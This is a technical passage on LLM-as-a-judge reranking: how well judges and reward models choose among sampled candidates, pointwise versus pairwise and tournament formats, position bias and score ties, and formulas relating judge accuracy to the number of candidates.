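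A pairwise judge is at a disadvantage here because it compares two solutions at a time and cannot take into account that, say, seven of the ten candidates agree. The vote uses only that information. Zhou and colleagues point out that a judge that simply picked the most common answer would have ranked among the best on these two datasets.

The best reward model had a mean of 0.113, higher than the means of eight of the ten judges. The two judges that did better have 70 billion parameters, compared with the reward model's 27 billion. The reward model scores each candidate once, so it needs ten short evaluations, while a pairwise judge needs 90 longer ones. For reranking alone, most of the 2024 judges offered no advantage over a good reward model.

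Reward models had a clearer lead in step-level beam search. JETTS treats each line of a solution as a step. The evaluator ranks ten partial solutions and keeps five, the generator writes two possible next lines for each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps instead of whole answers, averaged a helpfulness of 0.195 with only 7 billion parameters. The best judge, SFR-Judge 70B, averaged 0.138. The judges had been trained on complete answers, not partial ones. But letting the generator finish each partial solution before the judge ranked it did not help consistently. In mathematics it improved the results of seven judges and slightly hurt three, and in code it helped five and hurt five.

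### What judges trained since then can do

The judges in JETTS date from 2024. FARE, a pair of judges released in October 2025, does much better on the same candidates. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, 2025) trained FARE on 2.5 million examples, with an emphasis on reasoning. For part of the data, they had 12 models write up to 20 answers to each question, graded the answers against the known solution, and paired right answers with wrong ones.

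The judge is trained in a loop. Its current version evaluates each example four times, a program discards the evaluations with the wrong verdict, and the judge is trained on one of the rest. The improved judge then evaluates the next batch. In this way the judge learns to produce the kind of explanation that leads it to correct verdicts, without copying a stronger model.

FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and FARE-8B from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The table compares them with earlier methods on MATH. FARE-20B and gpt-oss-20B wrote an explanation before each verdict, while FARE-8B gave only the verdict.

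| Generator | Greedy | Majority vote | SFR-Judge 70B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-8B | FARE-20B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.70 | 33.08 | 36.71 | 29.83 | 35.73 | 49.85 | 53.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.81 | 52.49 | 51.81 | 51.06 | 53.47 | 64.66 | 68.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.10 | 62.61 | 64.05 | 61.56 | 65.03 | 74.24 | 78.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.99 | 69.26 | 68.20 | 70.32 | 70.17 | 78.70 | 82.78 |

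With FARE-20B as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B solved twice as many problems as it did with greedy decoding, and more than Llama-3.1-70B did with greedy decoding. FARE-20B beat majority vote by 9 to 17 points. Even FARE-8B beat majority vote for all four generators, which no judge in the original study did. On MATH, the rule that a small judge can't help a much larger generator no longer holds.

FARE-20B improved on greedy decoding for all four generators on all six mathematics and code datasets. FARE-8B did so in 19 of the 24 cases. Its five failures were on CHAMP, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, all with generators of at least 32 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues didn't report reranking results for instruction following, so it's unclear whether the newer judges also do better on IFEval.

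FARE-20B reranked about as well without writing an explanation. Its score when reranking Llama-3.1-8B's answers was 50.83, slightly higher than with an explanation. So the judge doesn't need to write out its own solution to recognise a correct one, at least on problems like these.

The MATH result may not carry over to unfamiliar problems, because FARE-20B's training data included problems from MATH. Xu and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the style and topics were still familiar. The training data also included answers from 12 models, one of which was Llama-3.1-8B. Familiarity with the generator seems to matter less than familiarity with the problems. FARE-20B closed 85 per cent of the gap between greedy and oracle selection for Llama-3.1-70B and 79 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, neither of which was among the 12. On CHAMP, which was not a source of training problems, it closed an average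 of 36 per cent. CHAMP may be harder to judge, but 36 per cent is probably a better guide to unfamiliar competition mathematics than the MATH result.

Mix-GRM, an 8B judge, reached a similar level with far less data, about 30,000 examples (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Beyond Length Scaling*, March 2026). Its training examples used two styles of explanation. For questions of preference, they used "breadth", in which the judge compares the answers on many separate criteria, such as clarity and tone. For questions with a correct answer, they used "depth", in which the judge first solves the problem itself and then judges the answers against its solution. A second stage of training rewarded only correct verdicts, and after it the judge used the intended style 95 per cent of the time, up from 73.

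On the JETTS candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, Mix-GRM scored 43.2 on MATH, compared with 37.7 for RM-R1, another judge trained by reinforcement learning, and 35.2 for FARE-8B. Mix-GRM's score corresponds to a helpfulness of 0.64, below FARE-20B's 0.87 but well above the 0.42 of SFR-Judge 70B, which is almost nine times Mix-GRM's size.

The two styles could also explain the differences between domains in JETTS. After the first stage of training, a judge that used only the breadth style did better than a conventional one on preferences (69.3 per cent correct against 68.2) but worse on questions with a right answer (70.2 against 72.2). A judge that used only the depth style did worse than the conventional one on preferences (65.9) but better on questions with a right answer (72.8). In one chemistry example from Zhang and colleagues, the breadth judge chose a wrong answer because that answer discussed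 all the options in detail. The depth judge worked out which reaction would occur and chose the shorter, correct answer. The 2024 judges did well on AlpacaEval and poorly on code, which would be expected if they had mostly learned to compare chat replies on qualities like thoroughness.

### Is code still a weak spot?

Judges no longer generally do harm on code, but the gains are uneven. The next table gives helpfulness on each dataset, averaged over the same four generators and calculated from the scores Xu and colleagues report. Both judges wrote explanations.

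| Dataset | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | FARE-20B, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| GSM8K | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.84 |
| CHAMP | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| MBPP+ | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.38 |

On HumanEval+, reranking with FARE-20B closes about 70 per cent of the gap between greedy decoding and always choosing the best candidate, close to its result on MATH. On BigCodeBench, it closes 22 per cent. For Llama-3.1-70B, reranking raises the BigCodeBench score from 45.44 to 47.54, while the best candidates would have scored 62.63. On more than 15 per cent of the tasks, the judge chose a program that failed even though at least one of the ten candidates worked.

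Without any special training as a judge, gpt-oss-20B already beat greedy decoding in all 12 combinations of generator and code dataset. FARE's training on evaluation examples then added 8 to 20 points on MATH but less than 2 on BigCodeBench. Most of the progress on BigCodeBench since the 2024 judges therefore seems to come from better underlying models.

Among the judges that Zhang and colleagues compared, Mix-GRM also had the best results on MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, though its lead was largest on reasoning-heavy tests such as MATH.

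Extra computation for the judge doesn't fix the problem either. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues had FARE-20B choose between a correct and an incorrect program for MBPP+ tasks. It was right 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts lowered this to 57.3 per cent, although voting raised accuracy on most other subjects. Majority voting removes random errors, so the judge's errors on these programs are probably systematic. A program can look correct but fail on an unusual input, and a judge that only reads the code can't check this directly.

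### How much room is there for improvement?

Even an excellent judge can't help much if the greedy answer is usually right. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the judge's gain has two parts. Let $a$ be the share of problems the judge gets right among those where the greedy answer is wrong but another candidate is right. Let $c$ be the share it gets wrong among those where the greedy answer is right. If the greedy answer is one of the candidates, then

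$$J-G=a\,(O-G)-c\,G$$

The first term is the gain from correcting greedy mistakes, and the second is the loss from abandoning correct answers. When $G$ is high and close to $O$, the judge has few mistakes to correct and many correct answers it could lose.

A judge that corrects half of the greedy mistakes it could correct ($a=0.5$) would still beat greedy decoding on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B if it abandoned up to 58 per cent of the correct greedy answers. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-72B, it could abandon only about 1 per cent. Greedy decoding solves 95.68 per cent of the problems there and a perfect judge would solve 97.88 per cent, a difference of 29 problems out of 1,319. FARE-20B gained four problems. $c$ also tends to be lower on easy datasets, because most of the other candidates are correct too, but reranking has very little room to improve on the greedy answers.

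The same limit appears in planning tasks with diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and fill in the tokens in any order. In *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, Su and Zhang (2026) restricted these models to answers that satisfy stated constraints, such as available flights and opening hours. They compared a greedy version of their decoder, which commits the model's most probable valid choices at each step, with one that samples eight valid plans and selects one.

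In trip planning, selecting among candidates gave lower accuracy than greedy decoding for all three models. Dream-7B fell from 92.1 to 82.9 per cent correct, LLaDA-8B from 84.7 to 72.2 and LLaDA-1.5 from 78.7 to 72.2. Perfect selection would have added only 4.2 to 10.7 points to the greedy scores. Each model selected plans using its own estimate of how probable each written-out plan was, so the result doesn't measure a judge's skill. But the maximum possible gain depends on the candidates and would have been the same for any judge.

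Meeting planning left far more room to improve on greedy decoding, which often produced schedules that satisfied all the constraints but left out people the user could have met. With four people to meet, LLaDA-8B's greedy schedule was optimal 41 per cent of the time, while at least one of its sampled candidates was optimal 75 per cent of the time. When Su and Zhang had the model act as a judge and choose from a list of the candidates, its choice was optimal 73 per cent of the time. The judge beat greedy decoding in all nine combinations of model and number of people, closing between 41 and 100 per cent of the gap between greedy decoding and the best candidate. It did so even though it repeated its choice in only 43 to 78 per cent of trials when the list was reordered. Several candidates may have been equally good, and greedy decoding made so many mistakes that even an unreliable judge could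 do much better.

Reranking can gain little even where perfect selection would gain a lot. On BigCodeBench, perfect selection would add between 13 and 25 points for the four general generators, about as much as on MATH, but reranking with FARE-20B adds between 2 and 10. The generators in all the JETTS comparisons date from 2024. If a newer generator solves nearly all of GSM8K or MATH at the first attempt, a judge can add almost nothing there. The gains in the tables therefore carry over only to tasks that the newer model gets wrong about as often as the 2024 generators got these benchmarks wrong.

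## Should the judge compare candidates in pairs or score them one at a time?

Judges usually tell two answers apart more reliably when shown them side by side, mainly because a judge that scores answers separately gives many of them the same score. But comparisons take much more computation, and a judge that compares pairs more accurately doesn't always choose better among several candidates. In one experiment that varied both the question and the format, asking about separate aspects of an answer, such as calculation errors or domain knowledge, usually made a bigger difference than showing the judge two answers instead of one.

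### How each format works

Pointwise scoring takes one call per candidate, and the calls can run at the same time because they don't depend on each other. If several answers share the highest score, a program picks one at random.

JETTS uses a round robin, in which the judge compares every candidate with every other one. A candidate can therefore lose one comparison and still come first.

In a knockout tournament, the program pairs the candidates, drops the loser of each match and repeats with the winners until one remains. Each match removes one candidate, so $N$ candidates need $N-1$ matches. With ten candidates, the four rounds have five, two, one and one matches, and a candidate without an opponent advances to the next round. The rounds have to run one after another, and a single loss eliminates even a good answer.

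| Format | Judgments for $N$ candidates | Calls for ten candidates | Calls if both orders are tried | Answers read, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | $N$ | 10 | – | 10 |
| Knockout | $N-1$ | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Round robin | $N(N-1)/2$ | 45 | 90 | 180 |

The last column matters because the judge reads two answers in each comparison. A round robin in both orders takes nine times as many calls as pointwise scoring, but the judge reads 18 times as many answers.

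### Position bias

A judge's tendency to favour an answer for its position in the prompt can change in size, and even in direction, from one set of answers to another. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), GPT-5-mini compared pairs of solutions to problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. It chose the first solution 35 per cent of the time when GPT-5.2 had written them and 68 per cent of the time when Qwen3-8B had. A fixed correction for each judge would therefore not work.

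The usual remedy for a judge's sensitivity to order is to run each comparison in both orders. When the two verdicts disagree, Zhou and colleagues give each candidate half a point, which works in a round robin because points add up over many comparisons. Guan and Du choose a candidate at random instead, because a knockout match needs a winner.

Swapping the order of the answers cancels the judge's position bias but doesn't improve its ability to tell which answer is better. If a judge always chose the first answer, each of ten candidates would get half a point from each of its nine comparisons. All ten would finish with 4.5 points, and the final choice would be random.

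### Why separate scores produce ties

Zhou and colleagues also had judges rate single answers from 1 to 5, and found ties much more common than with pairwise comparison. They reported the worst, average and best results that the ties allowed. If three answers share the top rating and two are correct, the problem scores 0 at worst, 2/3 on average and 1 at best. Lenient scoring makes ties worse, since a judge that gives eight of ten answers a 5 rules out only two.

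A longer scale doesn't help if the judge uses only part of it. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Two answers to the same prompt got equal scores 66.5 per cent of the time, and on 99 per cent of prompts at least two of the four candidates shared the top score. If the judge had used 20 values evenly and independently, only about 5 per cent of pairs would have tied, so its scores must have clustered on a few of those values.

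Landesberg also estimated how much a coarse scale reduces recovery, the share of the gap between random and perfect selection that the judge closes, when the judge's underlying accuracy stays the same. Estimated recovery was 57.6 per cent with continuous scores, 54.9 with 20 levels and 40.8 with five, so moving from continuous scores to a five-point scale loses almost a third of it.

Scoring each answer several times breaks some ties without comparing answers in pairs. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 per cent and raised accuracy from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. Landesberg got almost the same accuracy, 51.0 per cent, by scoring every answer once and rescoring only the top two when their scores were close. This took an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

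### Better verdicts on pairs, worse choices among four

Landesberg tested both methods on 7,000 pairs of answers, again with GPT-5 as the judge. Each pair got one verdict from the answers' separate scores and another from a prompt that showed both answers and asked for "A", "B" or, if they were truly indistinguishable, "TIE".

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties (%) | 59.8 | 3.9 |
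| Correct when there was no tie (%) | 75.2 | 81.1 |
| Correct with ties counted as half (%) | 60.5 | 80.6 |
| Recovery (%) | 21.1 | 61.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores were tied but the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 was given both answers together, it chose a winner in 97.9 per cent of these pairs, and its accuracy on them was 78.5 per cent. It must have detected differences that its separate scores did not reflect.

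The result slightly overstates the accuracy of both formats, because 500 of the pairs set a serious answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. Accuracy also depended heavily on the difference in quality between the answers, rising from 66.3 per cent when the difference was small to 94.1 per cent when it was large.

Landesberg then combined the comparisons to choose among four candidates, and recovery rose from 20.7 to 51.3 per cent on 3,741 prompts. However, all six comparisons were available for only 0.02 per cent of prompts. The result reversed in a stricter test that compared every pair of candidates on every prompt.

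| Judge and format | Calls per prompt | Recovery (%) | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, pointwise | 4 | 26.2 | 199,087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, round robin | 6 | 12.3 | 478,549 |
| GPT-5, pointwise | 4 | 79.8 | 180,389 |
| GPT-5, round robin | 6 | 68.6 | 370,950 |

The round robin used more than twice as many tokens as pointwise scoring and chose worse answers with both judges. A version with only four comparisons per prompt did slightly better than the full round robin but still worse than pointwise scoring.

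The reversal could be partly chance, because the strict test used only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. In the main experiment, which used 5,000 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for recovery was about ±2 points. With the same noise per prompt, it would be about ±16 points for 100 prompts and ±25 for 40. The gaps between the formats are only 14 and 11 points, although sharing the same prompts makes these differences somewhat less noisy. The 40 prompts also can't be typical of the 5,000, because GPT-5's pointwise recovery was 79.8 per cent in the strict test and 21.0 per cent in the main experiment.

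If the reversal is real, position bias may have contributed. Six calls for four candidates means that the judge saw each pair in only one order. If the program always put the lower-numbered candidate first, candidate 1 would come first in all three of its comparisons and candidate 4 in none, so the bias would consistently favour particular candidates. The strict test may also have contained more closely matched pairs, where comparison is least accurate. Landesberg concludes that pairwise judging helps only when the judge is accurate enough at the particular task.

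Pairwise comparison can also amplify the biased preferences of language-model judges, as Jeong and colleagues report in *The Comparative Trap* (2025), which Landesberg cites. One plausible reason is that differences in length or polish are obvious when two answers appear together, while working out which is correct takes effort.

Ties offer some protection against such a bias, because when a judge can't separate two answers, the choice between them is random. Forcing the judge to pick a winner removes that protection. On DeepSeek-Coder's MBPP+ programs, for example, eight pairwise judges did worse than random selection, so a judge that tied every program would have beaten them.

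### Comparing one aspect at a time

Guan and Du combine a knockout tournament with several narrow questions. The generator writes eight candidates. In each match, five copies of a judge model compare two solutions, each on one aspect. For mathematics, the five prompts cover calculation errors, domain knowledge, edge cases, the handling of units, and overall quality and clarity. Each copy sees the pair in both orders and may declare no preference. The solution with more votes advances, and a coin toss settles ties. Seven matches with five aspects and two orders take 70 calls.

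Two comparisons separate the effect of judging by aspect from the effect of judging in pairs. In "aspects, one at a time", the same judge models assess each solution alone on the same aspects and approve or reject it, and the solution with the most approvals wins. In "general question, pairs", the knockout stays the same, but the judge answers "which solution is better?" five times instead of assessing five aspects.

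The tests used 150 problems from AIME and 93 from HMMT, both mathematics competitions, and 300 multiple-choice questions from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a very difficult academic test. The tests also included two chess tasks with 300 positions each. In chess validity, the model has to complete a legal move. In chess optimality, it has to find a strong move, and a chess engine scores the resulting position in pawns. All other scores are percentages.

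| Generator and selection method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess validity | Chess optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-3.1-Pro** | | | | | |
| Majority vote | 96.67 | 50.54 | 48.00 | 99.00 | 0.031 |
| Reward model | 97.33 | 50.54 | 43.33 | 98.00 | 0.107 |
| General question, pairs | 95.33 | 49.46 | 43.33 | 96.67 | 0.093 |
| Aspects, one at a time | 96.67 | 50.54 | 46.33 | 97.33 | 0.056 |
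| Aspects, pairs | 98.00 | 54.84 | 49.67 | 98.67 | 0.166 |
| **GPT-5.2** | | | | | |
| Majority vote | 66.00 | 26.88 | 12.00 | 52.67 | 1.866 |
| Reward model | 68.00 | 30.11 | 11.67 | 58.33 | 1.666 |
| General question, pairs | 69.33 | 31.18 | 11.00 | 61.67 | 1.519 |
| Aspects, one at a time | 78.00 | 36.56 | 12.67 | 62.00 | 1.856 |
| Aspects, pairs | 82.67 | 39.78 | 15.00 | 70.00 | 1.982 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | |
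| Majority vote | 21.33 | 7.53 | 11.33 | 10.67 | 0.586 |
| Reward model | 24.00 | 6.45 | 12.00 | 11.00 | 0.577 |
| Aspects, one at a time | 28.67 | 7.53 | 11.33 | 10.33 | 0.677 |
| Aspects, pairs | 31.33 | 10.75 | 14.33 | 15.67 | 1.221 |

Comparing aspects in pairs gave the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and task. Its lead over judging the same aspects one at a time was statistically clear in seven of the ten combinations with Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2.

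Comparing candidates in pairs with a general question did much worse than comparing them in pairs on separate aspects, although it used the same judge model and the same number of calls. It also did worse than judging aspects one at a time in nine of the ten combinations. On AIME with GPT-5.2, 69 per cent of the problems were solved using the general question in pairs, 78 per cent using separate approvals on five aspects, and 83 per cent using the aspects in pairs. Guan and Du suggest that five answers to one general question tend to repeat the same error, while five different questions produce more varied errors. Every aspect prompt also includes an instruction to think out loud, which could explain part of the gap if the general prompt lacks one.

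GPT-5.2's scores look low for that model, and Guan and Du don't report its reasoning effort or temperature. Majority voting solved 66 per cent of AIME with GPT-5.2, but 88 per cent with the smaller and older Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5.2 probably answered with little or no reasoning, and the chess-validity prompt told it to give its answer before explaining it. The judge may therefore have supplied reasoning that the generator had skipped, and letting GPT-5.2 think for longer could have achieved the same result at lower cost.

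With Gemini-3.1-Pro, the gains over majority voting were smaller: 1.3 points on AIME, 4.3 on HMMT and 1.7 on HLE. The model's baseline results are also puzzling, because it solved almost all of AIME but only half of HMMT. Grading may partly explain this, since HMMT answers are often expressions that are harder to match automatically than AIME's whole numbers.

Guan and Du report both a single-sample score and the oracle score for one case, GPT-5.2 on chess validity. The next table uses the single-sample score as the random baseline. The recovery values and call counts are calculated from their results and design.

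| Selection method | Judge calls | Correct (%) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 52.67 | −0.21 |
| Single sample | 0 | 57.33 | 0 |
| General question, knockout | 70 | 61.67 | 0.19 |
| Aspects, one at a time | 40 | 62.00 | 0.21 |
| Aspects, knockout | 70 | 70.00 | 0.56 |
| Aspects, double elimination | 140–150 | 72.33 | 0.66 |
| Aspects, round robin | 280 | 75.67 | 0.81 |
| Oracle | – | 80.00 | 1 |

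Double elimination drops a candidate only after two losses. Guan and Du recommend the ordinary knockout because it provides most of the benefit of a round robin. It does, but the round robin solved 17 more of the 300 problems than the knockout, so the extra calls may be worthwhile when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

The score also depends on the random draw. With GPT-5.2 on HMMT, five draws gave scores between 36.56 and 40.86 per cent, and the lowest only equalled the score from judging the aspects one at a time.

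With 16 candidates, the method came close on HMMT to an oracle that always picks a correct candidate when there is one. With GPT-5.2, it solved 41.9 per cent of the problems, and 43.0 per cent had a correct candidate. On HLE, it solved 15.3 per cent, although 28 per cent of the questions had a correct candidate. Those questions are multiple choice, so a candidate can get the right letter by luck, without a sound argument for the judge to recognise.

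Judging aspects separately also lets users add their own preferences. When Guan and Du added a conciseness vote with three times the normal weight, the chosen AIME solutions became 13 to 16 per cent shorter. No weight they tried reduced the number of correct answers on AIME or HMMT by more than three.

### Making scores finer

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes how to keep numerical scores but avoid ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A judge normally outputs only its most probable score. Suppose it gives one answer a 60 per cent chance of a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of a 5, and another answer a 90 per cent chance of a 4 and a 10 per cent chance of a 5. Both would normally get a 4, but their weighted averages are 4.4 and 4.1, so the first answer wins.

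The method averages these weighted scores over several criteria and repeated evaluations:

$$s_{ck}=\sum_{v=1}^{G}v\,P_{ck}(v),\qquad R=\text{mean of all the }s_{ck}$$

Here $P_{ck}(v)$ is the probability that the judge gives the score $v$, on a scale from 1 to $G$, for criterion $c$ in repetition $k$. The weighted score from that evaluation is $s_{ck}$, and $R$ is the attempt's final score. The main experiments used 20 score levels, eight repetitions and three criteria: whether the work met the task's requirements, whether the output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors. The judge reads two attempts together and scores each, so the method combines pointwise scoring and comparison.

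In one example, the judge evaluated a correct and an incorrect attempt at a database task 100 times. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, it scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and the two equally 88 times, so breaking ties at random would choose correctly about 56 times. With weighted scores, the judge chose correctly 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-level scale.

On pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on long tasks in a computer terminal, ordinary scoring produced ties in 26.7 per cent of comparisons, while weighted scoring produced none. A single weighted evaluation was 74.7 per cent accurate, about as good as the average of 16 ordinary ones. Using 16 weighted evaluations raised accuracy to 77.5 per cent. Splitting the question into three criteria also helped, but less than in the tournaments. Each criterion alone was 75.2 to 76.4 per cent accurate,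 and the three together reached 78.3 per cent.

Such probabilities can be overconfident. Landesberg found in a test on 490 pairs that when the judge's token probabilities favoured answer A by 98 per cent on average, A was better only 61 per cent of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability in words cut the average error by more than half. Overconfidence does less harm in reranking, though, because only the order of the scores matters.

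The method modestly improved task success. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) announced in April that it had raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8 to 86.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts at each task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, published in July, GPT-5.5 made the attempts and success rose from 83.1 to 86.5 per cent. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1 per cent, so the method recovered 0.38 of the possible gain. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the July gain was about three tasks.

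On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the judge chose among candidates from three models. Its choices scored 78.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.1 for the three models and 84.4 for perfect selection. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8 per cent alone, so a user who already knew which model was best would have gained only 1.4 points by adding the other two and the judge.

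Each comparison takes 24 evaluations, eight for each of three criteria, and every evaluation includes two complete records of an agent's work. To reduce the number of comparisons, the method first arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each candidate appears once as the first of a pair and once as the second. It then compares every candidate only with the $k$ leaders, which brings the total to $N+k(N-k)+k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. Ten candidates with two leaders need 27 comparisons, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

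### When no pairwise format beats greedy decoding

A better judging format can't make up for a judge that is too weak for the task. Ugan, Züfle and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following*, tested several formats for IWSLT 2026, a speech-translation competition. Their system had to transcribe, summarise and translate recordings and answer questions about them. It produced 17 candidates for each input: a greedy answer, a greedy answer made from shorter audio segments, and 15 samples. The judge was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model that can process the audio.

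The first row gives the scores for greedy decoding, and the other rows give changes from those scores. Transcription is measured by word error rate, so a negative change is an improvement. In the sequential format, the judge compares the greedy answer with another candidate, then compares the winner with the next candidate, and so on through the rest.

| Selection method | Judge calls | Transcription errors | Questions | Summaries | Translation |
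|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 40.77 | 37.24 | 29.38 | 75.28 |
| All 17 at once | 1 | +4.16 | −4.25 | −2.03 | −1.35 |
| Sequential | 16 | −5.62 | −3.78 | −1.71 | −1.02 |
| Knockout | 16 | −1.83 | −3.25 | −1.52 | −0.63 |
| Round robin | 136 | −1.39 | −3.36 | −1.84 | −1.51 |
| Similarity to other candidates | 0 | +3.09 | +0.22 | −0.79 | +0.27 |
| Oracle | – | −32.10 | +14.42 | +3.85 | +6.11 |

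All the comparison formats scored below greedy decoding on questions, summaries and translation, even though the oracle shows better candidates were available. The round robin made more than eight times as many calls as the knockout and did no better. The sequential format had the best average of the pairwise formats, but only because of its transcription score, and the test covered transcription in English alone.

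Ugan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to position bias. The judge wrongly chose the first answer more often than it wrongly chose the second, by 35 percentage points in the sequential format but only 3 in the round robin. Both formats used the same judge, so a simple preference for the first position can't easily explain the difference between formats. In the sequential format, the first answer is always either the greedy answer or a candidate that the judge has already preferred, so some of the apparent position bias may be a consistent preference for particular answers.

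Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the candidate most similar to the others, took no judge calls and stayed closer to greedy decoding on questions, summaries and translation. It extends majority voting to free text, where no two answers match exactly. The best overall method combined it with the probability that a model assigned to each candidate, and used a pairwise comparison only when the two disagreed. This combination cut transcription errors by 19 points and improved translation by 1.1 points, but lost 3.3 points on questions and 2.2 on summaries. Ugan and colleagues used the combination in their final system for English and Chinese, but not for German and Italian, where reranking had lowered the scores.

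## How many candidates are worth sampling when the judge makes mistakes?

More candidates always help if the judge prefers correct answers to wrong ones on every question, even by a small margin. But real judges prefer wrong answers on some questions, and on those questions each extra candidate lowers the chance of picking a correct answer. The best number of candidates therefore depends on both how many mistakes the judge makes and how they are spread over the questions.

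### Two candidates

Suppose that the generator answers a question correctly with probability $p$. When the judge sees one correct and one wrong answer, it picks the correct one with probability $q$. Two independent candidates are both correct with probability $p^2$, and then the judge can't go wrong. Exactly one is correct with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then the result depends on the judge. The probability that the selected answer is correct is therefore

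$$J=p^2+2p(1-p)q$$

Random selection scores $R=p$, and oracle selection scores $O=1-(1-p)^2$. Subtracting $R$ from each gives

$$J-R=p(1-p)(2q-1),\qquad O-R=p(1-p),\qquad \text{recovery}=\frac{J-R}{O-R}=2q-1$$

Recovery here depends only on the judge, because $p$ cancels out. A judge that chooses at random has $q=0.5$ and recovers nothing. With $p=0.6$ and $q=0.8$, the selected answer is correct with probability 0.744, compared with 0.60 for random selection and 0.84 for the oracle, so recovery is 0.6.

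### More candidates in a knockout

A knockout tournament repeats this choice. The winners of two separate matches come from different samples, so they are independent, and each is correct with probability $J$. Putting that value back into the formula in place of $p$ gives the accuracy after the next round:

$$p_{i+1}=p_i+(2q-1)\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

The table assumes that a single candidate is correct with probability $p=0.6$. Coverage is the probability that at least one candidate is correct, $1-(1-p)^N$, which is also the oracle's score. The other columns give selected accuracy, the probability that the judge's final pick is correct.

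| Candidates | Coverage | $q=0.8$ | $q=0.4$ | $q=0.8$ on half the questions, 0.4 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.744 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.858 | 0.503 | 0.680 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 0.453 | 0.692 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.403 | 0.686 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.309 | 0.652 |
| 512 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.192 | 0.596 |

With $q=0.4$, the judge picks the wrong answer slightly more often than the right one. This happens in every round of the tournament, so accuracy falls towards zero even though the set almost certainly contains a correct candidate.

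The last column is closer to a real judge. Its average $q$ is 0.6. Accuracy rises until eight candidates and then declines, because it has little room left to rise on the questions the judge handles well and keeps falling on the others. With 512 candidates, accuracy is lower than with a single random answer. If $q$ had been 0.6 on every question, accuracy would have reached 0.736 with eight candidates and continued rising towards 1.

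### Coverage is not accuracy

Coverage never falls when the user adds candidates. *VerifiAgent* (2025) cites a study by Brown and colleagues in which coverage grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. Selected accuracy can be much lower than coverage, especially on hard questions. If $p$ is 0.05 and $q$ is 0.8, eight candidates give a coverage of 34 per cent but a selected accuracy of 19 per cent. With 64 candidates, the figures are 96 and 54 per cent.

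The gap arises because a lone correct candidate among eight has to win three matches in a row, which has a probability of $0.8^3$, or 51 per cent. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a similar loss among judges for research agents, which were less accurate at picking the verified answer from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than from a single pair. The drop was largest when the judges had to compare long records of the agents' work.

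### Where the simple formula fails

The formula is for independent errors, but a judge may repeat its error when it sees the same pair again. If errors were independent, a judge with $q=0.8$ could reach 0.896 by taking the majority of three verdicts. But repeated votes did not help FARE-20B on MBPP+ programs. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem states that a majority of independent voters, each better than chance, becomes more reliable as the group grows. Guan and Du note that shared errors among language models limit the theorem's use.

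The value of $q$ also varies with the question and the pair. For example, if the judge gives all the candidates for a question the same score, $q$ is 0.5 for that question and sampling extra candidates doesn't help.

Some questions have no correct candidate at all, which was true of nearly half the hardest MATH problems with ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

### A proof that more candidates can be enough

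Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout can reach any accuracy short of 100 per cent on a question that meets two conditions. The generator must have some chance $p>0$ of solving it. The judge must also pick the correct solution with probability at least $q>0.5$ for every possible pair of a correct and a wrong solution. If the judge compares each pair $K$ times and the majority decides, then

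$$P(\text{failure})\le(1-p)^N+\lceil\log_2N\rceil\,e^{-2K(q-0.5)^2}$$

The term $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that no candidate is correct. The exponential term bounds the chance that a correct candidate loses one of its at most $\lceil\log_2N\rceil$ matches. The first term shrinks exponentially with the number of candidates, and the second with the number of comparisons.

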